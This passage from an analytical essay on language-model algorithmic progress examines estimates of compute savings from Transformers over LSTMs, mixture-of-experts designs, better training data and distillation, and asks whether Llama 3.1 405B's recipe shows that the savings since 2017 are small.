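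Other estimates at intermediate sizes are lower than the curve predicts. The first version puts the gain from the Transformer at 91 for the larger runs of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues note that Sanderson and colleagues estimated only 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. They also cite Ho and colleagues for a gain of 60, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives only about 7. These estimates are imprecise, and Ho and colleagues' figure mixes models of many sizes, but they all suggest that the gap might widen more slowly than the curve implies.

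Small errors in the exponents also have a large effect at this scale. With an LSTM exponent of 0.070, the Transformer's advantage at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 2,200. An exponent of 0.075 lowers it to 500, and 0.065 raises it to 12,000. The drop from 725 to 352 between the two versions of the paper is small by comparison.

Gundlach and colleagues reply that their Transformer exponent agrees with independent work. Porian and colleagues, using the same tokenizer and similar data, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, but with a different tokenizer and text. These comparisons are reassuring about the Transformer, but the LSTM's exponent matters just as much, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs to check it against. They accept that better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's curve.

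A related worry is that the LSTMs had only one layer, so they only became wider as they grew, while the Transformers became both wider and deeper. The team chose one layer because earlier research had found it best for LSTMs with about 10 million parameters, and because a two-layer version did noticeably worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Doing so lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so they weren't deliberately weakening the baseline.

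These are good answers for models with up to 11 million parameters. They are less convincing for an LSTM trained with 10^25 FLOP, which engineers would not build with a single layer. The team also left out LSTM designs from after 2018. That is right for a historical baseline, but the comparison therefore can't show how good LSTMs would be today if researchers had kept improving them. The advantage of Transformers in very large runs is probably smaller than the curves suggest, although it would be surprising if it stopped growing just above the largest scale tested.

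Some readers objected that the paper ignores most of what developers have done recently. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen untested methods from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including Muon and a compressed form of attention. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers 2012 to the first half of 2023 to match the period Ho and colleagues had studied. This is a fair defence of the comparison with 22,000. But the totals for 2025 come from extending the same curves to larger runs, so they include no methods from the two years up to 2025.

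In the post for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the results give quite a bit of support to scale-dependence as an explanation for fast measured progress, and mentions a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning methods also changed the slope of the training curves. But Ho is wary of relying too much on a single paper, especially one that uses other people's estimates for data and leaves out post-training. After speaking with Gundlach, Ho says the experiments were small because compute was short, and would like somebody to repeat them at a larger scale.

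The paper's first version found a total gain of 2.23-fold a year, well below Ho's guess of 10-fold. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before the post even though training compute hardly grew. Gains that appear only when runs get larger can't easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

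## How much do mixture-of-experts models save?

The totals above include a fixed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers. Two studies that fitted scaling laws to these designs found larger savings that grow with compute. One found a 7-fold saving at about 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. For current designs, a factor of about 4 to 7 looks most likely for runs between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. These figures cover only arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models also need more memory and more communication between chips than dense models, so developers can't use the whole saving.

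### How the router saves compute

Most of a dense Transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these blocks with layers that each contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Many recent designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

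Adding experts increases the total number of parameters, so the model can learn more. But each token still uses the same number of parameters (the active parameters), so the compute per token hardly changes. The only extra arithmetic is scoring the experts, which takes little compute unless there are very many of them.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a good example because *Kimi K2* (2025) gives its dimensions. Of its 61 layers, 60 each contain 384 experts plus a shared one. Each expert has three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters. Together, the experts have 44 million × 385 × 60, or about 1.02 trillion, of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. In each of these layers, a token goes to eight experts and the shared one, so it uses only 44 million × 9 × 60, or about 24 billion, of the expert parameters. Attention and the other parts that always run bring the active parameters to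 32.6 billion.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a dense model with 1.04 trillion parameters on the same text would have taken 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times as much. That dense model would almost certainly have been better than Kimi K2, so the compute multiplier is almost certainly below 32. Its exact value depends on how large a dense model must be to match Kimi K2 after training on the same text. That size is presumably between 32.6 billion and 1.04 trillion parameters, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to 32.

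### Estimates from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models, because routing is hard to set up and measure at small scale. Their factor of 2 is an approximate upper limit based on five earlier papers, one about image recognition. The two larger estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Both papers fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts and dense models and calculated how much more compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. Moonshot only compared sparse models with sparser ones.

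| Source | Saving | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Up to 2 | Various | Earlier papers with differing rules |
| Tian and colleagues | Just over 7 | About 10^22 | Dense model with the same loss and training text |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 10^20 | Dense model with the same loss, with the best size and amount of text for each |
| *Kimi K2* | 1.69 | About 10^20 to 10^21 | Model using 1 in 48 experts against one using 1 in 8 |

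Tian and colleagues, who work at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data for both kinds of model. At every budget they tested, up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the loss kept falling as they added experts, even when each token used only 0.8% of them. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts, their fitted law works out to roughly:

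compute multiplier ≈ 7.2 × (C / 10^22)^0.10

Here C is training compute. The multiplier is about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and grows by 26% with each tenfold increase.

They then tested the prediction directly, which gives much better evidence than comparing extrapolated curves. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.855 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used 7.1 times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher average benchmark score (45.5 against 44.0), but it did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, but the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. If the mixture-of-experts model's loss was 0.01 higher, the multiplier would be about 6 instead of 7, based on the Chinchilla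 constants.

The factor of 20 is such a comparison. The largest model in the experiments by Krajewski and colleagues had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active, and no model was trained on more than 130 billion tokens. Their largest mixture-of-experts run therefore used less than 10^20 FLOP, while the dense model they compare it with would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. They also report a saving of more than 40-fold beyond 10^25 FLOP. Their rounded published coefficients give a saving of about 19-fold near 10^20 FLOP but only 28-fold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 40-fold figure seems to depend on very small details of the fit.

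### Why the estimates disagree

The 7-fold and 20-fold savings apply to different amounts of compute, and at equal compute the gap between the two estimates is wider. At 10^20 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues find a 20-fold saving, while the formula from Tian and colleagues gives only a 4.5-fold saving.

Tian and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. One is that the earlier models were twice as sparse, but by their own formula this would only raise the 4.5 to about 5.5. Another is that Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, while Tian and colleagues adjusted the settings for each compute budget. A poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the saving, as it did in many optimizer papers. This seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but confirming it would require a rerun with tuned settings.

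The third reason is how finely each design divides its experts. Older designs made each expert as large as the block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them. This keeps the total and active parameter counts the same, but each token can go to many more combinations of experts. By their fitted formula, splitting every expert into 16 lowers the loss about as much as doubling the size of the model. Tian and colleagues tried even smaller experts and found that the loss eventually rises again. Finer division may help explain why 20 and 4.5 are both higher than the 2 from older papers, but it doesn't explain why 20 is higher than 4.5.

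The results in *Kimi K2* suggest a smaller saving. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model that used 1 in 48 of its experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one that used 1 in 8, 1.39 times less than one that used 1 in 16, and 1.15 times less than one that used 1 in 32 (the ratio in DeepSeek-V3). Each doubling of the number of experts reduced compute by a factor of about 1.2. The formula from Tian and colleagues predicts a factor of about 2 for going from 1 in 8 to 1 in 48, somewhat more than the measured 1.69. If the three doublings between a dense model and 1 in 8 also saved a factor of 1.2 each, the 1-in-48 model would need about 3 times less compute than a dense one. The true number is probably higher, since the first few doublings tend to help most.

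*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but that figure doesn't isolate the savings from mixture-of-experts. The new model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or 1 in 56, compared with 1 in 48 for Kimi K2. If the earlier pattern holds, that change is worth only about 4%, so most of the gain must come from other changes to the architecture, the training recipe and the data.

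Researchers have also disagreed about whether the saving grows or shrinks with compute. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it shrinks, and predicted that dense models would do better beyond about a trillion parameters. But they trained all their models on the same 130 billion tokens, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage that grows with their size, because they need more text than dense models. According to the fits by Tian and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^22 FLOP does best with about 1.8 times as much text as a dense model trained with the same compute.

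This convincingly answers Clark, but it doesn't show how quickly the saving grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. The saving would then be about the same at every scale.

### Equal memory and equal hardware

None of the multipliers above account for memory. Ant Group's 17.5-billion-parameter model used a seventh of the dense model's compute, but it takes nearly three times as much memory to store. A dense model of the same size would have been harder to match.

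*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) therefore compared the two kinds of model using the same total parameters, compute and data. The researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, and chose the proportions of the dense models carefully. Mixture-of-experts models could still outperform dense ones, but the best used about 20% of their parameters for each token, compared with 3% in Kimi K2. Those that used a larger or smaller share did worse.

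A sparse model uses less compute per token than a dense model with the same total parameters, so it can process more tokens for the same compute budget. If it uses 20% as much compute per token, it can process roughly five times as many. Li and colleagues also kept the amount of distinct text equal by training the sparse models on the same text several times, and these models still had an advantage.

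The case against large multipliers is that much of the saving comes from having far more parameters than a dense model trained with the same compute, and that the advantage shrinks when a developer doesn't have the extra memory, not that mixture-of-experts models lose a fair comparison. Gundlach and colleagues list this study among their sources for the factor of 2. But requiring equal total parameters is much stricter than requiring equal compute, so the study doesn't set an upper limit on the saving in FLOP.

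Memory also limits what people can do with a finished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes four dense models with 0.9 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest of them intended for mobile devices. The two largest models, with 36 and 375 billion parameters, use mixture-of-experts designs.

Even a developer with plenty of memory loses part of the saving during training. The experts are spread across many chips, which have to keep sending tokens to one another. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model has too many experts, each one also gets too few tokens at a time, and the saving in FLOP no longer shortens the run.

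Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), of Amazon, estimated how much this matters in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion parameters and combined it with a model of how fast a real cluster could train each design. When they counted only FLOP, the sparsest design in their range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for each token, was always the best. But when they instead fixed the hardware and time, at four servers of NVIDIA B200 chips for five days, a less sparse design was best, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower. By the Chinchilla constants, that difference is worth a factor of roughly 1.4 in compute at this scale, which is about what a developer would lose by choosing a model by its FLOP count alone.

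These overheads are a good reason to expect the most extreme designs to save less in practice than in theory, though they don't change the compute multiplier.

### Replacing the factor of 2

Forethought cites the estimates of 7 and 20 as evidence that a factor of 2 is too low. The argument is strong for recent models, even without the estimate of 20. It is weaker for the period Gundlach and colleagues try to explain, which ends in early 2023, because the finely divided designs behind the larger estimates mostly came later. They acknowledge that the savings from newer ways of adding experts may depend on scale, but leave these methods out because of their timing. A factor of 7 therefore shouldn't be used to close their remaining gap to 22,000.

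It does affect the total since 2017, however:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts factor | Saving since the 2017-style Transformer | Without the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 7.4 | 36 | 10 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 2 | 25 | 2.7 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 9.8 | about 120 | 13 |

The larger factors come from the formula by Tian and colleagues, and the other gains are the ones Gundlach and colleagues used. The last row applies the formula well beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to. All four rows depend on the assumption that the gains multiply, which nobody has tested for this combination.

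Nesov left out the Chinchilla rule. Without it, even the larger totals of 10 and 13 fall within Nesov's range of 5 to 20. But replacing Nesov's factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs with 7 raises Nesov's own product from 10 to 35, above the top of that range. To reach Helm-Burger's 1,000, other improvements would still have to contribute a factor of 8, even in the most favourable row.

The formula also implies that the advantage of an unchanged mixture-of-experts recipe over a dense Transformer grows as training runs get larger. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the advantage grows by about 16% a year instead of staying at a factor of 2.

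## How much of the gain comes from better data?

The totals for the period since the 2017 Transformer have so far left out the gains from better training data. In the most direct test, by Patel and Han, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes by 3.7. But the two gains seem to overlap, and once a developer has a modern recipe, newer data may cut compute by a factor of only about 4. These results all come from small training runs, and the gain from filtering web pages probably shrinks as runs get larger.

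### Seven years of recipes and seven years of data

Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb has about a trillion English tokens, which a classifier picked from a larger web collection. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes training the classifier and checking its choices by training models on them.

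Since loss is a poor basis for comparing datasets, Patel and Han used it only to choose model sizes. For each combination of recipe and dataset, they trained models of several sizes at a given compute budget and found the size with the lowest loss on unused text from the same dataset. They then scored the models on their ten benchmarks, a mostly multiple-choice set called OLMES. They repeated this at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to get curves of score against compute. The multiplier is the horizontal gap between an old curve and a new one, so if reaching some score takes 10^19 FLOP with the 2019 data, a multiplier of 12 means it takes about 8 × 10^17 with the 2025 data.

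By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply. The factor of 12 therefore reflects the quality of the data rather than its quantity.

Better data saves a factor of 1.51 in compute per year, and better recipes save a factor of 1.24. If these gains multiplied, they would save a factor of 1.87 a year, or about 44 over six years. Patel and Han measured a factor of only 1.57 a year when both changed, or about 15 over six years.

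They nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

This explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% comes from noise and from interactions between recipes and data.

But the additive formula can explain a high percentage of the variance even when the gains overlap heavily. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and consider only the first and last years. Relative to the 2019 starting point, the new recipe alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, the new data alone by 12, and both together by 15. The additive formula would explain 94% of the variance among these four cases, even though the joint saving is only a third of the product of the two separate savings. The effect of data is so large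 that it accounts for most of the variance whether or not the gains overlap.

If Patel and Han measured each gain separately from the 2019 starting point, the value of better data depends on which recipe a developer already uses. Switching to the new dataset reduces the compute needed by a factor of 12 with the old recipe, but only by about 4 with the new one (the combined saving of 15 divided by 3.7). Switching to the new recipe reduces it by a factor of 3.7 with the old data and about 1.25 with the new. Better data therefore saves more compute than the new recipe, whichever change comes first.

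The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but gave much worse results, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText in larger runs. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the better of two newer datasets depended on the test. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, gave better results on school-style exams such as MMLU, while DCLM-Baseline did better on tests of everyday common sense.

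Patel and Han list several reasons why the 3.7 estimate for recipes could be wrong. They mainly tuned the peak learning rate, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars. They trained every model with the same tokenizer and on passages of 2,048 tokens, which hides gains from better tokenizers or longer passages. They also didn't test synthetic text or text newly written by experts.

They also think model research shouldn't be measured by efficiency, because its main contribution was to make large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting bigger models into memory. They compare a modern model to a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster than a sailboat but can carry far more cargo. This is a good reason not to treat 3.7 as the full value of seven years of model research, since an old recipe could fail completely above some size and experiments at 10^19 FLOP wouldn't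 show it.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge suggested testing a 2022 training recipe and a 2025 one on data from each year, with equal compute, and expected most of the gain to come from the data.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though their designs and training setups are nearly identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset that included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions, and was much closer to the tasks developers test. Millidge compares this to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 might still know more about things that aren't tested, such as obscure forum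 posts from 2008.

Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed and can't give a multiplier. Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies. Companies evidently expect this data to improve their models. But much of it goes into post-training, and paying experts to teach a model a new skill isn't quite the same as saving compute on an existing one. Millidge admits that the essay contains no detailed evidence, so Patel and Han's result adds useful evidence, especially as they found a large effect without the synthetic data that Millidge emphasises.

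In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one user first took the work of Gundlach and colleagues as support for Millidge, then withdrew the claim after one of the researchers explained that they measured progress by loss and didn't attribute the unexplained part to data. Another commenter pointed out that the 22,000-fold estimate is also based on loss, so better data may hardly have affected it. That is a good objection to using Patel and Han's factor of 12 to fill the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, because a dataset can raise exam scores a lot without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia text.

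Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, sees some evidence in it that better data contributed to the gain. In a note to the February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho points out that in the fit, most of the progress came from more efficient use of data rather than of parameters. Ho considers this evidence weak because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

### Comparisons in larger runs

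In 2024, the DataComp-LM project compared web datasets in runs up to a thousand times larger than Patel and Han's. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. The project claimed a tenfold gain for its new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 3 as an upper limit on the gain from data. That is reasonable for a study that ends in 2023, but too low for the period since.

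The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the comparison. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study of more than 500 models, tests a way of choosing web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The method cut training compute by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered data and 2.1 compared with DCLM-Baseline. Dividing 4.7 by 2.1 implies that DCLM-Baseline gains only a factor of about 2.2 over the pool that both methods select from. That pool had already gone through basic cleaning, so the 2.2 covers only the final, strictest stage of filtering.

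### Does filtering still help in very large runs?

Filtering raises the average quality of the pages but leaves fewer of them. This is worthwhile in a small training run, which can't use most of the web anyway. A large run may use up the good pages and have to repeat them, and the model learns less from each repetition. Patel and Han add that a small model has little capacity for anything but the most useful text, while a large one can train on some low-quality text without much harm.

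Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the effect of filtering on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions of the sample. One used the rules behind the RefinedWeb dataset, which remove repetitive or non-English pages, among others, and kept 13% of the text. The strictest used the full DCLM-Baseline procedure and kept 2.1%. They trained models on each version, some for many passes through the same text, then measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

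With little compute, the raw sample gave the worst results. But for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. The researchers also tried adding pages with the words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of this scrambled text than with none. Their explanation is that a scrambled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

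The filtered versions were at a disadvantage because they were tiny. The strictest had only about 14 million tokens, so a long run repeated it hundreds of times. When Mohri and colleagues enlarged that version to 100 million tokens, the raw sample still gave better results, but training still repeated the filtered text many times. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the effect of running out of clean text than about any benefit of dirty text.

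Mohri and colleagues also found that as the sample grows, a model needs much more training before raw data gives better results than filtered data. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Extending this trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, they project that raw data would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP, about 26,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. By their estimate, basic filtering should keep saving compute for years.

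Stricter filters probably lose their advantage much earlier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that it is best to keep the top 3% of the pool at 10^20 FLOP but the top 30% at 10^23. If that trend continued, it would be best to keep the whole pool by about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the final stage of filtering would save no compute. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly ten times that much. This is a long extrapolation, since the study only trained models up to 10^22 FLOP. Up to that point, its new method kept a clear lead over DCLM-Baseline.

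Forethought treats the gain from filtering as shrinking with more compute, unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows. That seems right for choosing pages from a fixed archive. Patel and Han's factor of 12 comes mostly from selecting pages from Common Crawl, so it would probably be lower in a frontier run. The pattern may not hold for every kind of data work. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which a good enough way of discarding examples made the scaling curve steeper.

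### Distillation and synthetic data

Ordinary pretraining gives a model only the token that came next. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If "mat" follows "the cat sat on the", the student also learns that "sofa" was plausible and "seven" was not. The student therefore learns more from each token and can reach a given loss with less text.

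How much compute this saves depends on what goes into the count. In simplified form, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up three costs:

total compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The middle term is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the last is the cost of training the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, with a teacher of 3 billion parameters that itself trained on 60 billion. Suppose also that ordinary training would need 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP to produce an equally good student:

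| What the count includes | Compute for distillation (FLOP) | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^20 | 3 |
| Also running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 |
| Also training the teacher | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.8 |

The same experiment can thus look like a threefold saving in compute or an increase. If the developer trains two such students with one teacher and attributes half of the teacher's training compute to each, distillation takes about as much compute as training the students without it.

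Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law to students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found the same pattern. When they counted the teacher's training and produced only one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation could do better if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but ordinary training caught up beyond a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. A better teacher didn't always help, because a student can fail to imitate a teacher that is too far ahead of it.

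Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the new model is trained on text the stronger model generates. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on those tokens would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17 times less. Counting only the small model's training would leave out nearly all the compute used to produce it.

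Leaving out the teacher's training compute is still reasonable for some purposes. A company that wants to catch up with an existing model can often use that model, or one like it, without paying for its training. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher, though students sometimes beat their teachers in Busbridge and colleagues' runs. Ho thinks synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of Millidge's case, but notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models that used them.

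### Is a filter an algorithm or data?

DCLM-Baseline shows why algorithms and data are hard to separate. The dataset consists of Common Crawl pages selected with fastText, a simple program that classifies documents by their words and phrases. The filter was trained to recognise pages resembling popular explanations on Reddit and a collection of instructions and answers. It kept the highest-scoring pages and added no new text. A developer who filters the same archive with a better procedure gets the same result with less compute, which is what people normally mean by a better algorithm.

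On the other hand, the result is a file that anyone can download and use with any recipe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts data in a separate category, partly because Byrnes wants to know how much the learning algorithm itself has improved. His guess of a factor of 8 from data for nanochat is between the 4 and 12 above. *Algorithmic progress in language models* mentions both better data and better algorithms as sources of progress, and Ho now prefers the term "software progress", which covers both.

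One way to separate better methods from new inputs is to ask whether a developer in 2017 could have had the same saving just by knowing the method. For filtering, the developer mostly could have, because Common Crawl and fastText both existed, although later AI models generated most of the collection of instructions and answers used to train DCLM-Baseline's filter. To benefit from text that experts have written since then, the developer would need the text as well as the idea. Distillation would likewise require the teacher model. By this test, most of Patel and Han's data gain counts as a better method, while much of what Millidge describes is a new input.

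Filtering the data takes too little compute to change the answer for a large run. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a language-model classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in about 6,000 GPU hours. Even if each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of a modern chip, this would total 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. With fastText, the same job takes under 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs.

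Counting data changes the dispute between Helm-Burger and Nesov considerably. These are the savings since the 2017-style Transformer, including the Chinchilla rule and the larger estimates for mixture-of-experts designs:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Without data | Data saves a factor of 4 | Data saves a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 36 | about 150 | about 430 |
| 2 × 10^23 | about 120 | about 490 | about 1,400 |

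The lower factor is the better choice because the savings in the second column already include modern recipes, while the factor of 12 probably applies to an old recipe. Helm-Burger's 1,000 is therefore possible only if the full factor of 12 holds in runs 20,000 times larger than those that produced it and multiplies with all the other gains. The evidence on filtering suggests the factor would shrink instead.

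Counting better data could also push the totals above Nesov's range of 5 to 20. Nesov excludes the Chinchilla rule, and without it the totals are 10 and 13. A factor of 4 for data would raise them to about 40 and 50. But only part of that factor may count under Nesov's definition, because Patel and Han measured exam scores rather than perplexity.

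## Do conventionally built frontier models show that the savings are small?

Conventionally built frontier models are only partial evidence that the savings are small. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best models of 2024 with a conservative recipe, which makes it unlikely that any laboratory had a very large secret saving at the time. It is weaker evidence about the total savings since 2017, because its recipe already included many of the improvements from that period. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched Llama's loss with about 11 times less compute. Some small reasoning models now outperform Llama at mathematics and science with perhaps a hundredth of its pretraining compute, though they store far fewer facts.

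### Nesov's argument

Meta published Llama's recipe in detail. Nesov considers it the same as the Transformer++ in *Mamba*, with a multiplier of about 5, and it doesn't use mixture-of-experts. Meta trained the model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which Nesov thinks was roughly what the leading laboratories were using, and it performed nearly as well as their best models. Nesov concludes that those laboratories probably had no unpublished method that saved much compute. Nesov also argues that if the published methods together saved a great deal, the laboratories would have adopted them and pulled far ahead of Llama.

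If the improvements since 2017 multiply to 1,000 and Llama uses a factor of 5, somebody should be able to use the remaining factor of 200 to match Llama with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Nesov estimates that this would take six weeks on 128 H100 chips and cost about $300,000. Many competent teams could afford that, but in late 2024 no such model existed.

The closest example Nesov could find was Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Training the model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the predicted amount, and Nesov suspected that good post-training explained much of its ranking.

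### How close was Llama to its rivals?

Meta's own comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supports the claim that Llama was close:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

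The research firm SemiAnalysis found a larger gap. Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5 on its average of four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of the period is 100.

Such gaps can be roughly converted into compute. Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, here corrected for guessing.) At that slope, Claude's lead of 3.7 points over Llama is equivalent to 1.8 times as much compute, and GPT-4o's lead to 1.1 times as much. The slope is flatter among large models from major developers, which raises the figure for Claude to 2.8. Llama was therefore within a factor of about 3 of its rivals in effective compute on this test.

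But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much compute they used, so their multipliers could still be high. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used a tenth of Llama's compute, its multiplier over Llama would have been around 20. Models with quite different recipes and multipliers can also get similar scores, because developers choose when to release a model and few people pay attention to one that falls well short of the frontier.

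### What Llama's recipe already contained

Llama's design was conservative for 2024, but it included several improvements made since 2017. It used SwiGLU and rotary position encoding. Its tokenizer averaged 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same compute covered about 24% more text. Meta chose the model's size using its own scaling laws, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to the Chinchilla rule. It filtered web pages with fastText and with classifiers trained on quality labels from Llama 2. Post-training included DPO, the preference-training method on Helm-Burger's list.

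Nesov's factor of 5 leaves out most of this, as his definition requires. But he applies it to Helm-Burger's total of 1,000, which includes better data and, on a broad reading, the Chinchilla rule. On that broader count, Llama's own share is much larger. The combination tests gave 1.33 for the architecture, the Chinchilla rule adds nearly 10 for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and better data might add 4, which makes about 50 if the gains multiply. The prediction changes accordingly:

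| Llama's saving since 2017 | Saving left over from a total of 1,000 | Compute needed to match Llama (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 20 | 50 | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

The figure in the last row is close to what Yi-Lightning used. So the absence of a $300,000 model is good evidence against a total of 1,000 under Nesov's definition, but not under Helm-Burger's.

### Savings that nobody had tried at scale

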